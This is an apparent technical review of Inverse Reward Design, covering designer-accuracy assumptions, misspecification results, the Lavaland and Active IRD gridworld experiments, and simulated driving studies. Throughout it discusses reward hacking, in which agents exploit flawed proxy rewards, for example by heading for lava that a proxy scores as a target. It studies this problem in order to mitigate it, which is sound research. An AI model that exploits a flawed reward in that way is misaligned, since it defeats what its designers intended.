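The formula works for any designer accuracy β down to zero, so the method assumes less rationality than Carroll's description suggests. Carroll describes the proxy as near-optimal in training, which corresponds to a large β. To learn anything, the agent needs a designer whose β is above zero, and it must not overestimate that β.

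The condition about a simulator is odd, because IRD already needs one for its planning runs. Nobody can run a real economy a thousand times under different rewards. Without a good enough simulator, IRD fails for lack of a world model, however skilled the designer is. A simulator would also let the designer write a reward, watch a simulated decade, and revise, but her job still wouldn't be easy, because she would have to recognise a well-run economy when she saw one.

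### Three senses of "meaningful"

The conclusion depends on what counts as a meaningful reward. In the most demanding sense, maximising the reward must lead to good behaviour in any environment the agent might enter. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how many bits of information about the designer's preferences such a reward must contain (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). The bound is the product of a quantity that grows with the number of bits needed to identify a single safe outcome and, roughly, the number of safe outcomes the agent needs to have listed, since most of them will turn out to be unattainable. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

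The basic theorem makes the unrealistic assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. The paper also proves a version in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value, and argues that the list would still have to be about as long.

IRD doesn't require a reward that is right everywhere. For example, Alice's proxy can give lava any weight. But the theorem still applies to an IRD agent. Once the agent has drawn its posterior samples, the worst score they give a trajectory is a fixed function of that trajectory, so a risk-averse agent also maximises a fixed objective built from limited information. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent keep learning from the designer after deployment, through feedback and questions, and it could use IRD's posterior to choose what to ask.

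In a less demanding sense, the reward only has to be right in the training environment. This is the case Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have in mind, and their likelihood formula scores only behaviour there. In the weakest sense, the reward only has to do better than chance. This is all the inference strictly requires, but the agent then learns slowly. Suppose Alice's true reward is w1, which penalises grass, and β is 0.05 instead of 0.5. She then picks the dirt-path proxy only 55% of the time, and after seeing it the agent assigns 0.35 to w1, 0.35 to w2 and 0.29 to w3, barely different from the prior. The agent would need, on average, about 76 independent choices like this one to gather as much evidence against w3 as one choice gives at β = 0.5.

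"Better than chance" has to refer to behaviour, because weights that look nearly right can cause terrible behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy attaches a small reward to an intermediate step. The agent earns a large reward M for reaching the final goal, but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. It can average M/20 indefinitely by staying at the intermediate step, so it never goes on to the goal. A designer who only reads the weights might miss this problem, but would see it at once by running the proxy.

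*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) requires similarly little of the designer, but it trains an agent against a set of plausible proxies, defined as those sufficiently correlated with the true reward. Someone must still decide how much correlation to assume, much as someone must choose β in IRD.

### When the agent trusts the designer too much

The lava example shows how much the posterior depends on β. Candidates w1 and w2 both penalise grass, w3 barely penalises it, and only w2 penalises lava. The table gives the posterior for each proxy Alice might write, assuming equal priors.

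| Assumed β | Alice writes the dirt-path proxy (w1, w2, w3) | Alice writes the grass-path proxy (w1, w2, w3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.46, 0.46, 0.08 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.50, 0.50, almost 0 | almost 0, almost 0, almost 1 |

At β = 0 the agent ignores the proxy and keeps its prior. A risk-averse Rob still takes the detour around the lava because w2 is still among the candidates. This caution comes entirely from the prior, and it requires a cautious option to exist. A robot can go around the lava or stay put, but for a system that sets interest rates, even leaving them unchanged has consequences.

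Suppose the agent assumes β = 5, and Alice, who does mind grass, writes the grass-path proxy by mistake. Under w1 or w2, the agent assigns this mistake a probability of about 1 in 485 million. It therefore infers that she doesn't much mind grass, and gives w1 and w2 a combined probability of about four in a billion. Posterior samples will almost never include w2, so Rob drives across both the grass and the lava.

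The lava part of this failure comes from the short list of candidates. If the list contained a version of w3 that penalises lava, that version would tie with w3 and keep Rob out of the lava, but he would still ruin the lawn. At an assumed β of 0.5, the same mistake leaves w2 with a probability of 0.11, and 50 samples would include w2 more than 99% of the time.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove that, in general, the likelihood of the true reward after a suboptimal choice falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. In this example, that likelihood is at most e^(−4β), because the grass path scores four points lower under w1. In their gridworld simulations, overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. The table shows the same asymmetry, since the agent does only slightly worse by assuming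 β = 0.5 instead of 5 if Alice writes the right proxy.

They recommend measuring β by asking people to pursue a reward that the experimenters already know, then fitting β to the mistakes. With simulated people who made noisy choices, the fitted value worked about as well as the true one. The procedure is harder to apply to IRD, where someone would have to give Alice known preferences and see what rewards she writes for them. Her accuracy on a small practice problem may also be a poor guide to her accuracy when writing a reward for an economy.

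### Why repeated mistakes are worse than random ones

If Alice's mistakes are independent, more environments help. At β = 0.5 she picks the wrong proxy 12% of the time, so her correct choices eventually outweigh her errors. But if she always judges a path by its length and forgets about the lawn, she writes the grass-path proxy every time. Each of these proxies multiplies the odds of w3 over w1 by about seven, so after five environments the odds exceed 18,000 to one. More data then makes the agent more certain of the wrong answer, even though β = 0.5 was a cautious assumption. Ratner and colleagues' method would have this problem, because it multiplies the likelihoods from separate environments as if the errors were independent.

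Adjusting β is only a partial remedy. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, who focused on the most intense moment of an experience, or who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases but not for optimism. Even where it helped, it often did much worse than inference with the correct model of the bias.

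The agent can also be wrong about which options the designer considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) opens with a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she never notices the cheap packet. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. In IRD, the corresponding assumption is the set of proxies in Z(w). If Alice's software could only produce the dirt-path proxy, her writing it is no evidence about grass, and the correct posterior is one third each. An agent that thinks she rejected the alternative gets 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08.

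Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated demonstrations in gridworlds where the goal was worth 2 points. When the person could give the best demonstration, and the set of demonstrations they could give only partly overlapped the set the robot assumed, the error caused no regret on average. When the robot wrongly assumed that the person could give the best demonstration, average regret was 0.23 if the robot's set contained everything the person could do, and 2.06 if the sets only partly overlapped. The highest regret in that last group was 24.7 points. When the sets partly overlap, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set, and the robot then updates towards the opposite of the true reward.

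The same problem arises if Alice fails to notice something in her own training environment. Suppose Rob drives over a flower bed on the dirt path and she doesn't see it. IRD treats her satisfaction with the proxy as evidence that flowers don't matter. The protection against lava depends on lava being absent from training, so it doesn't extend to things that were present but that Alice overlooked.

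### How accurate the model of the designer has to be

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent can't learn both a designer's wishes and her errors from her behaviour alone. They represent a person as a reward function plus a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. Given a suitable planner, any reward is compatible with any behaviour. For example, a person who takes the dirt path may dislike grass and plan well, like grass but always choose the worst option, or want nothing at all and take dirt paths regardless.

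Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the strange ones either. A planner that always takes the given actions, paired with a reward of zero, is about as simple as any explanation can be. If a sensible planner and reward fit the data, so does the pair with both signs reversed, which takes only a few more words to describe.

In the lava example, reversing the planner means setting β to −0.5. Alice's correct dirt-path proxy then gives a posterior of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.78, the same as the mistaken proxy gave at +0.5. The right sign can't be determined from the proxy alone. IRD assumes that designers try to produce good behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They don't despair at needing one, because people judge each other's motives all the time and must share such assumptions to do so.

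Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a small error in the model can matter a great deal when a reward is learned from behaviour. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. For a wide class of models, including the exponential one, they prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can produce a large error in the inferred reward. For example, when rewards are very small, a person who slightly prefers dirt and a person who slightly prefers grass both behave almost at random. Their behaviour looks nearly the same, even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

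They also prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about how the environment works or how much the person discounts the future, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible. At that distance the two rewards are nearly unrelated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version of IRD has no discount rate, but it needs the designer's model of the training environment to match the agent's. A shared simulator helps because the designer judges the same simulated behaviour that the agent uses in its calculation.

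They cite a result that the exponential model tolerates any error in β, which seems to contradict the table above. This works because their learner sees the person's full policy, including how often each action occurs. Doubling β has the same effect on those frequencies as doubling the reward, so a learner with the wrong β recovers the right reward multiplied by a constant, and the ranking of policies stays the same. An IRD agent sees only one choice, which may be a mistake, and has no frequencies to compare it with.

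Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also begin with a case where inference fails badly. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person who differs very little from the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This person departs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

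They then assume that the probabilities of actions are strongly log-concave in the reward's parameters. Roughly, once an increase in some parameter has made an action less attractive, further increases can't make it more attractive again. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Improving the model of the person therefore tightens the limit on the error. They tested this with simulated biases and with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved their model from a near-perfect player towards the recorded ones, the error in the inferred landing position shrank.

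Skalse and Abate object that distance between parameters is the wrong measure, since two small rewards can be close together and still rank policies in opposite orders. They also object to the assumption that a single reward fits the data best. That assumption fails in the lava example, where w1 and w2 tie. The bound from Hong and colleagues is encouraging for weights that the training environment tests, such as the one on grass, but it gives no assurance about the weight on lava.

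### What inference cannot repair

So far, lava has had its own feature, so the agent could count lava cells even though it didn't know their weight. Suppose Rob's sensors can't distinguish wet cement from dirt. Two routes that differ only in cement then have identical feature counts, so they get the same reward under every candidate reward function, and their worst cases are the same too. Rob therefore has no reason to avoid the cement. Alice doesn't need to know the right weight for wet cement, but someone has to give Rob a sensor that can distinguish it from dirt.

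Other rewards fail because no combination of weights can express them. Suppose Alice's lawn can recover from one tyre mark but not from three. In one training environment, she accepts a single grass cell to save two dirt cells. With dirt at −1, the penalty for grass must be less than 2. In another, she sends Rob over nine extra dirt cells to avoid three of grass, so the penalty must be more than 3. No linear reward fits both choices, but Bayes' rule still produces a posterior that sums to one, with most of the probability on compromises that suit neither environment.

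*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains why tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this. Such methods compare candidate rewards on the assumption that one of them is correct. The paper proposes that the robot check how well its best candidate explains what the person did, and rely less on that input when the fit is poor. It demonstrates this on a seven-joint robot arm.

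The check would rarely work for IRD with only one written reward. The proxy is normally among the candidates, and a designer who wanted exactly what she wrote would have good reason to write it, so at least one candidate fits well. Only conflicting choices from several environments, like the two lawns, can reveal that something is missing. Mindermann and colleagues loosen the restriction by letting the true reward be non-linear while asking the designer only about linear ones, but the true reward still has to be in the larger set.

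Even when the candidate reward functions include the true one, worst-case planning keeps Rob away from gold as well as lava, and the probability of a loss hardly matters. If only 1% of the posterior probability is on reward functions that penalize the unfamiliar red cells, 500 samples will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time, and Rob will stay away. Drawing more samples makes him more cautious, though he learns nothing from them. Alice doesn't have to foresee every hazard as long as Rob can sense the relevant differences, but she has to include in training anything she wants him to use.

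### Easier jobs for the designer

The usual reply to Carroll is that designers rarely write a good reward in one attempt. They try a reward, watch the agent, and adjust the reward, so they mostly need to recognise good behaviour. This makes the task much easier when the results are visible, as when a robot drives over a lawn. With an economy, a policy may look successful for ten years and cause a crisis in the eleventh. A designer who stops watching after ten years will give the agent strong evidence for the wrong reward.

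The designer can also work on one environment at a time. Ratner and colleagues found that this works best when a complicated reward breaks down into simpler ones for each environment and the number of environments is moderate. The designer still needs a workable reward for each environment, and the environments together have to cover what matters. It isn't obvious how to divide up an economy, where wages, prices and trade affect one another. In their user experiments, Ratner and colleagues also showed participants the desired trajectory and had them write a reward that produced it. Participants never had to work out what good behaviour would be, which Carroll doubts people can do.

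A third option is the menu of rewards in Active IRD. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the person as picking the reward that best encourages the desired behaviour. All the rewards on the menu can be bad, since only the comparison matters. The agent also has the full list of her alternatives, so it can't make the peanut mistake about the menu, although she may still overlook an item on it. She still has to predict or watch the behaviour that each reward causes and tell which is best.

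Other methods require different things of people. Learning from demonstrations requires someone who can perform the task, and Carroll notes that people can't do this for a robot with ten arms. Learning from comparisons only requires someone to compare two trajectories, but Carroll adds that the trajectories must be long enough to show long-term effects and clear enough for a person to interpret. An agent that buys one of 100 flights illustrates the trade-off.

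| Input | What the person must do | Most that one answer can convey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written reward | Find weights that make the agent buy a good flight | 6.6 bits |
| Choice from five rewards | Say which of five resulting flights is best | 2.3 bits |
| Demonstration | Pick a good flight | 6.6 bits |
| Comparison | Say which of two flights is better | 1 bit |

A written reward can convey no more than a demonstration could here, because IRD uses only the flight that the reward produces. Writing a reward makes more sense when a person can describe a task but not perform it.

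These figures are maximums for someone who never makes mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are the most informative feedback when people are very accurate, but comparisons are better when people are unreliable. A demonstrator picks from a huge number of options, many of which reveal little, whereas an agent can choose a pair of trajectories that makes either answer useful. In their study of seven people using awkward controls, participants answered comparisons almost perfectly but gave much worse demonstrations. For the same reason, menus are better than written rewards when the designer lacks the skill to write a good reward.

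The methods can also be combined. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a person writes a proxy reward, an agent trains on it, and the person then compares the agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy. The method changes the reward only for steps that the proxy wrongly scored as good. The person can start with a flawed reward, but someone has to supply the reference policy, and the person has to notice when the trained agent does worse.

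## Simulated experiments in gridworlds

In the first tests of IRD, researchers fixed a true reward, produced the proxy by computer, and watched how the agent behaved in environments it had not seen.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a gridworld called Lavaland around the story of Alice and Rob. Rob moves in four directions over four types of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. Under the true reward, he should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. A program draws the maps at random, favouring those where neighbouring cells have the same terrain. Training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps add 5% lava and keep the same ratio of dirt to grass, at 66.5% and 28.5%.

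The group compared three agents. A literal agent maximises the proxy as written. The other two run IRD and plan for the worst case, one with the Sample-Z approximation and one with MaxEnt-Z. The score is the share of test runs in which Rob touches lava.

A robot that never moved would get a perfect score on this measure. The group gave no figures for how often Rob reached the target or how much reward he lost to detours. The unfamiliar terrain is also always lava and never gold, so the experiments include no case where avoiding it is a mistake.

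In the side-effect condition, every terrain type has its own feature, including lava. The experimenters drew the proxy's weights at random, so its weight on lava was arbitrary, and a robot that followed the proxy literally might well head for lava. IRD's one assumption about a designer's choice is that the proxy produces good behaviour in training, which a random proxy need not do. The condition therefore tests only whether the agent treats a weight as unreliable when it made no difference in training.

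The reward-hacking condition gives Rob two sensors that each report grass, dirt or target, for a total of six features. The sensors always agree in training. On the test map, one sensor reads lava as a target and the other reads it as grass, so a proxy that relies on the wrong sensor rewards Rob for reaching lava. For example, a proxy might give +10 for a target and −2 for grass, based only on sensor one. Because the sensors agreed in training, only the sum of their weights affected Rob's behavior there. Rewards that move some or all of the weight to sensor two therefore fit the evidence equally well.

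| Candidate reward | Value of a real target | Value of a lava cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All weight on sensor one | 10 | 10 |
| Weight split evenly | 10 | 4 |
| All weight on sensor two | 10 | −2 |

The literal robot values both cells at 10 and goes to whichever is closer. The risk-averse robot compares the worst cases, 10 and −2, and goes to the real target.

Both IRD agents touched lava less often than the literal agent in both conditions. *Inverse Reward Design* shows these results in a bar chart without exact figures. The chart's scale runs to 40%, so even the literal agent avoided lava in most runs.

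### When lava has no feature of its own

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called the first two conditions unrealistic because an engineer who had built a lava detector would presumably have thought about lava. In two harder conditions, Rob gets 50 raw measurements for each cell and no terrain labels. The program draws each cell's measurements from a normal distribution with an average and spread specific to its terrain type. Alice wants to give +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and she forgets that lava exists.

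She can turn those numbers into a reward in two ways. In the raw-observation condition, the experimenters sampled 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains and fitted a linear regression to predict the reward from the 50 measurements. In the classifier condition, a program first sorts each cell into dirt, grass or target, and the reward depends on the label.

A smaller example shows how IRD can avoid lava without a lava feature. Suppose Rob measures only brightness and heat, and that dirt reads (1, 0), grass (2, 0) and lava (1.5, 5). Nothing in training is hot, so the weight on heat doesn't affect Rob's behaviour there and stays uncertain in the posterior. Some samples will give heat a large negative weight, so Rob will go around the lava if it plans for the worst sample. With 50 measurements and only three familiar terrains, training leaves many such combinations of weights almost untested.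 The method still requires lava's measurements to differ from those of the familiar terrains.

The IRD agents did about as well with raw observations as with ready-made features, but every agent did much worse with a classifier.

The literal agent performs badly because the classifier has no category for lava and must label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target. A single lava cell mislabeled as a target is enough to attract Rob. If a map has five lava cells and the classifier independently mislabels each one as a target a third of the time, the chance of at least one such error is 87%.

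The IRD agents have difficulty when Alice's proxy comes from the classifier, because they look for a linear reward over the raw measurements and the classifier's labels are not a linear function of those measurements. The inference has to find weights that reproduce Rob's training behaviour and also work out which weights that behaviour leaves uncertain. When the proxy comes from the regression, it is itself a linear reward over the measurements, so an exact match exists. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that finding weights that reproduce the behaviour is considerably easier with raw observations.

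The weak result matters more for practical use, because Alice's reward in the original story also depends on a terrain classifier. Even the classifier condition is an easy test of the method, since numbers normally distributed around each terrain's average are much simpler than camera images or the features a neural network learns from them.

### Getting worst-case planning to work

In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell said that his first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely and that he took a long time to find out why. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the posterior unchanged, so that constant drifts at random during sampling. If one sample's constant drifts far below the others, that sample becomes the worst case for every route. Rob then plans with that sample alone, even if it gives lava a high reward.

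A shared reference point removes the drift, and the choice of point also determines what Rob does when he is very uncertain. If the samples all assign the same value to his starting cell, he tends to stay there. If they assign the same value to the average feature counts from training, he tries to cross a similar mix of terrain. Hadfield-Menell concluded that someone has to tell the robot what to do when it is uncertain, because it can't infer that from its own uncertainty.

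The group's preliminary comparison covered six planners, one for each combination of the three reference points and the two ways of taking the worst case. Taking the worst case separately at every step made the biggest difference. An example without reference points shows why this can help. In it, Rob has drawn two samples from the posterior and can take either a shortcut over four cells of dirt and one of lava or a detour over eight cells of dirt.

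| | Dirt weight | Lava weight | Shortcut | Detour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample A | −0.5 | −10 | −12 | −4 |
| Sample B | −2 | +5 | −3 | −16 |
| Worst case for the whole route | | | −12 | −16 |
| Worst case at every step | −2 | −10 | −18 | −16 |

If Rob picks the worst sample once per route, he takes the shortcut through the lava. Sample A penalises lava heavily and dirt lightly, and sample B does the opposite. He would go around the lava only if a third sample penalised both heavily, and a small set of samples may not include one. Picking the worst weight at every step combines the two heavy penalties even without such a sample.

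The group compared six planners on the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, then used the best one in the main experiment, which included both conditions again. The literal agent had no comparable tuning, so some of IRD's advantage in those two conditions may come from picking the best planner. This is less of a concern for the conditions with 50 measurements.

Hadfield-Menell also explained in the interview why he used risk-averse planning instead of improving the prior. The experiments used a normal distribution for the weights, which he put down to laziness. It is symmetric, so unfamiliar ground is as likely to be a magic carpet as lava. A prior with a long tail on the bad side would make Rob careful even if he maximised expected reward, but someone would have to specify that tail. Risk-averse planning makes him wary of the unknown without a precise prior. A gridworld where the unknown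 is always lava guarantees that this wariness is correct.

### Active IRD and its questions

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues wanted more information from the designer than a single proxy reward can give. In their flight-shopping example, Alice's final reward shows only that the $7 flight is best. To learn what she thinks of overnight flights, the agent has to ask about flights she would not choose. It asks her to choose between a reward that would make it buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it buy an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, so she must be willing to pay extra to avoid flying overnight.

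In Mindermann and colleagues' method, the agent updates its posterior with the IRD formula after each choice from such a menu, then asks again. The agent can learn much more from repeated questions than from a single choice. If Alice never makes mistakes, picking her favourite from five rewards has only five possible results, while comparing them two at a time can reveal her whole ranking, which is one of 120 possible rankings.

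The agent picks the question from which it expects to learn most:

expected information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the agent cannot predict Alice's answer. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the true reward, because Alice answers inconsistently. Without it, the agent would waste questions on near-ties that she answers almost at random.

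In the earlier lava example, suppose the agent is unsure whether the true reward is w1, which penalises grass, or w3, which hardly does. It asks Alice to choose between the dirt-path and grass-path proxies. With β = 0.5, she picks the dirt-path proxy with probability 0.88 under w1 and 0.15 under w3. The agent's overall prediction is close to even, so the first term is almost 1 bit. The second term is 0.57 bits, which leaves 0.43 bits of expected information. If the agent is instead unsure between w1 and w2, which differ only on lava, Alice's answers have the same probabilities under both, so the expected information is zero. It would also be zero for any other question about the same lava-free map, which is why Active IRD, like IRD, cannot learn about features missing from training.

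Mindermann and colleagues tried two kinds of query. A discrete query is a list of complete reward functions, which the agent draws from a pool of 100 random proxies. There are about 75 million ways to choose five rewards from 100, so the agent builds the list greedily, starting with a random reward and then repeatedly adding the one that most increases the expected information. This takes about 400 evaluations.

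A feature query fixes most of the weights and lets the designer set the remaining one to three. The designer could do this with sliders, watching the behaviour change as each one moves. The agent chooses which weights to free and what values to give the fixed ones. To calculate the expected information from a query, it allows nine values for a single free weight, or three values each for three free weights, which makes 27 reward functions. Even the most computationally demanding settings took only a few seconds per question on one graphics processor.

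### What the Active IRD experiments found

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In flight shopping, the agent picks one of 100 flights, each with 20 randomly drawn features, after which the task ends. The other task, Chilly World, is a 10-by-10 grid with random walls and 20 objects. The agent should approach hot objects and keep away from cold ones. The features are the distances to the objects, and the agent has to learn each object's temperature in one training map. In the test maps, the same objects are in different places.

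The agent asked 20 questions in each experiment. After every answer, Mindermann and colleagues measured its regret across 100 new environments. Regret is a more complete measure than lava contact because it counts reward lost for any reason. The agent planned with the average of the posterior rather than for the worst case, so these experiments did not test risk-averse planning.

The first experiment compared full IRD with small queries that the agent picked at random. Full IRD is equivalent to a query that contains every possible proxy, which is why this comparison used only 10,000 candidates. Mindermann and colleagues repeated full IRD 20 times to see what it would converge to, although it normally runs once. Full IRD did better on the first question, but small queries led to lower regret in the test environments after as few as five questions. Asking Alice for her favourite of all the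 proxies is very informative the first time, but asking again mostly confirms her answer. Small queries often leave her favourite out, so she has to reveal how she ranks the rest.

Actively choosing the queries helped further, especially later on, when a random query was unlikely to address what the agent still didn't know. The greedy method did as well as a search through 10,000 random queries. For feature queries, choosing both the free weights and the fixed values worked best, but choosing only the free weights still worked well and took less computation.

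Larger discrete queries also reduced total regret over the 20 questions. Mindermann and colleagues point out that this result depends on the unrealistic assumption that people choose from long lists as accurately as from short ones.

The most surprising result is that the agent could learn a non-linear reward by asking only about linear ones. The simulated designer's true reward was quadratic, meaning that pairs of features interact. The agent could still recover these interactions because the designer judges the behaviour that a reward produces, whatever form the reward takes. Suppose Alice likes standing near either of two heaters but finds both together too hot. She prefers the first heater to none, the second heater to none, and the first heater to both. No linear reward fits all three preferences, because the second requires a positive weight on the second heater and the third requires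 a negative one, but a quadratic reward can fit them by penalising the combination.

When the agent wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident but still had high regret, so a drop in the agent's uncertainty is poor evidence that the inference worked.

The simulated designer in these experiments chose among rewards using the same exponential formula that the agent used to interpret her choices, with β = 0.5 for both. The agent therefore had an exact model of how accurate its designer was and what kind of mistakes she made. Bayesian inference should work under those conditions, and the experiments confirm that it does, even with a pool of only 100 proxies. They can't show what happens when a person makes a systematic mistake.

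A small student project from 2023 reused the Active IRD code to build a risk-averse variant that asks each question on a batch of 12-by-12 maps instead of one. The variant came close to the best possible reward after about 30 updates, compared with about 50 for the original, but each map in a batch needed its own simulated answer. While the agent was still unsure of the true reward, its cautious planner earned less than a planner that used average rewards. The Lavaland experiments left out this loss of reward.

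### Why the researchers chose small worlds

Carroll's survey attributed the restriction to gridworlds to the computation required, and Hadfield-Menell's 2021 thesis gives this some support. He writes that Sample-Z is feasible in environments where inverse reinforcement learning runs efficiently, and leaves larger environments to future work that would use learning to reduce the computation. But the 2017 paper gives no running times. Its Lavaland experiments show that the inference is feasible on a small grid, but they don't measure how the computation grows with grid size.

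Mindermann and colleagues gave a different reason for focusing on simple environments. They described their work as a conceptual investigation and said that such environments "do not require a huge engineering effort to get results". They saw no conceptual difficulty in moving to realistic environments with non-linear rewards, but expected inference in more complex spaces to be challenging. Their flight-shopping task was also not a gridworld, but it is easier than one because it involves only a single decision.

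A small world also lets researchers check the answer. Mindermann and colleagues used a finite set of candidate rewards so that they could compute the posterior exactly and rule out sampling error. Measuring regret takes a lot of planning too. With 100 test environments and 20 questions, the agent has to plan 2,000 times to produce its scores, and the experimenters need 100 more runs to find the best possible behaviour. Inference with a pool of 100 proxies takes only 100 runs. If each run took an hour, inference would take about four days on one machine and evaluation almost three months. So a team with enough computing power to use IRD on a harder task might still prefer to test it in a gridworld.

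*Mavrl* (2026), a newer paper on a related problem, describes a neural network that infers a posterior over rewards from several types of human feedback. It reports results on both discrete benchmarks and continuous control tasks, where an agent moves simulated bodies instead of stepping between cells. Researchers still use small discrete tasks even when their methods no longer depend on them.

Gridworlds also let researchers break one assumption at a time. Freedman and colleagues did this by studying robots that are wrong about which options a person has. The explainer *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* describes their maps as 20-by-20 grids in which every cell has a lava value between 0 and 1. The researchers knew the true weights and had introduced the error themselves, so they could measure how much regret it caused.

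Simulated experiments cover only the errors that a researcher thinks of simulating. They can also leave out useful things that real designers do. Hadfield-Menell noted in the AXRP interview that people tend to choose training environments that include whatever they consider important, so their choice is evidence about what they want. Lavaland's maps are generated by a program and don't provide this evidence. Finding out how accurately people write rewards, and what mistakes they make, requires human participants. Ratner and colleagues ran a study with human participants in 2018, using a modified Lavaland.

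## Experiments in simulated driving, and faster ways to infer rewards

Carroll's statement that IRD was restricted to simple gridworlds was already out of date when it appeared in December 2018. By June of that year, Ratner and colleagues had run inference with the same model of the designer on a robot arm with seven joints. Three years later, experiments in simulated driving provided a detailed account of the computation this inference takes.

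Designers of self-driving cars usually revise a reward when they come across a road where the car drives badly. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the computer look for such roads. Each time the designer writes a reward, the system uses IRD's formula to update a posterior over the true reward. It then proposes the new environment where the designer's next reward should give the most information about the true reward.

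A robot that can propose environments can learn about features missing from its training map, which Active IRD can't do. Suppose Rob can't tell whether the true reward is w1, which is indifferent to lava, or w2, which penalises it. He could propose a map with a short route over three cells of dirt and one of lava, and a detour over eight cells of dirt. At β = 0.5, Alice would choose the proxy that takes the short route with probability 0.92 if w1 is true and 0.08 if w2 is true. Her choice would give Rob an expected 0.61 bits of information, compared with zero for any question about the original, lava-free map. But someone still has to include a lava map among the environments that Rob can propose. Similarly, He and Dragan note that their method works best when the development environments cover everything the robot will meet later.

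### The merging task

The car starts in the middle of a three-lane highway and has to merge into the leftmost lane. Two other cars drive at constant speed, and two traffic cones stand on the road. The car's state consists of two position coordinates, a heading and a speed, all continuous. The planner controls its steering and acceleration. The reward is a weighted sum of six features.

| Feature | What it measures |
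| --- | --- |
| Speed | Squared difference from a goal speed |
| Control | Squared size of the steering and acceleration |
| Lane | Closeness to the centre of the target lane |
| Car | Closeness to other vehicles |
| Obstacle | Closeness to the cones |
| Fence | How far the car has gone past the edge of the road |

This reward is linear in its weights, as IRD requires, but most of the features are curved functions of the car's position or speed, so the engineers who chose them had already done part of the designer's work. He and Dragan also let the designer add a feature partway through. The system then recomputes its posterior from all the earlier rewards.

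He and Dragan varied the starting positions of the cars and cones to create about 274,000 development environments and 91,000 deployment environments. Other cars tend to start closer in the deployment set, which makes merging harder. The system represents its posterior with 500 weight vectors. In each round it draws 64 candidate roads and proposes the one with the highest expected information. Calculating this exactly would require averaging over every reward the designer might write next. They simplify the calculation by assuming that if a given weight vector were the true one, the designer would write exactly that vector.

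### Simulated designers and robotics experts

In the simulations, a program stood in for the designer and wrote noisy proxies for a known true reward over nine rounds. He and Dragan compared three ways of choosing the next road: by expected information, at random, and by a difficulty score that is high when cars and cones start close by. The program wrote a single reward for all the roads so far in one version and a separate reward for each new road in the other.

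In both versions, choosing roads by expected information led to the lowest regret on the deployment roads. It also did better than driving by the designer's latest reward as written, the comparison most relevant to IRD. The car planned with the average of the posterior, so the experiment did not test risk-averse planning.

The inference model assumed a β of 1, but the simulated designer's β was 0.1 divided by the number of roads. Overestimating β seriously hurt results in simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, but the method still did well here. One likely reason is that the designer's errors were random, so later rounds could correct them. The version with one reward for all roads also overcounts evidence. Each new reward covers the old roads again, but the update treats it as independent of earlier rewards, so after three rounds the first road has been counted three times.

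The roads chosen for the information they would provide were often not crowded. One had only two other cars, and the car still crashed there. Choosing roads by difficulty score kept producing similar busy roads, which the car had probably already learned to handle from earlier rewards.

He and Dragan then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution for a study over Zoom. The experts had ten minutes to learn the features and then designed rewards over four rounds. With three ways of choosing roads and three random seeds, this gave 36 reward designs. Since nobody knew the experts' true rewards, He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules: driving too fast, driving too slowly, uncomfortable control, hitting a car, hitting an object, leaving the road and entering the wrong lane. Rewards designed on the roads chosen to be informative led to the fewest violations on average in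 the deployment environments.

The experts also watched the car drive on each proposed road under their latest reward and rated its behaviour. By these ratings, the information method found more edge cases than the difficulty score did. In some of the cases that experts rated as the clearest failures, the car broke none of the seven rules. In several of these, it narrowly avoided a collision. He and Dragan take this as a reason not to search for rule violations directly, because rules miss behaviour such as tailgating.

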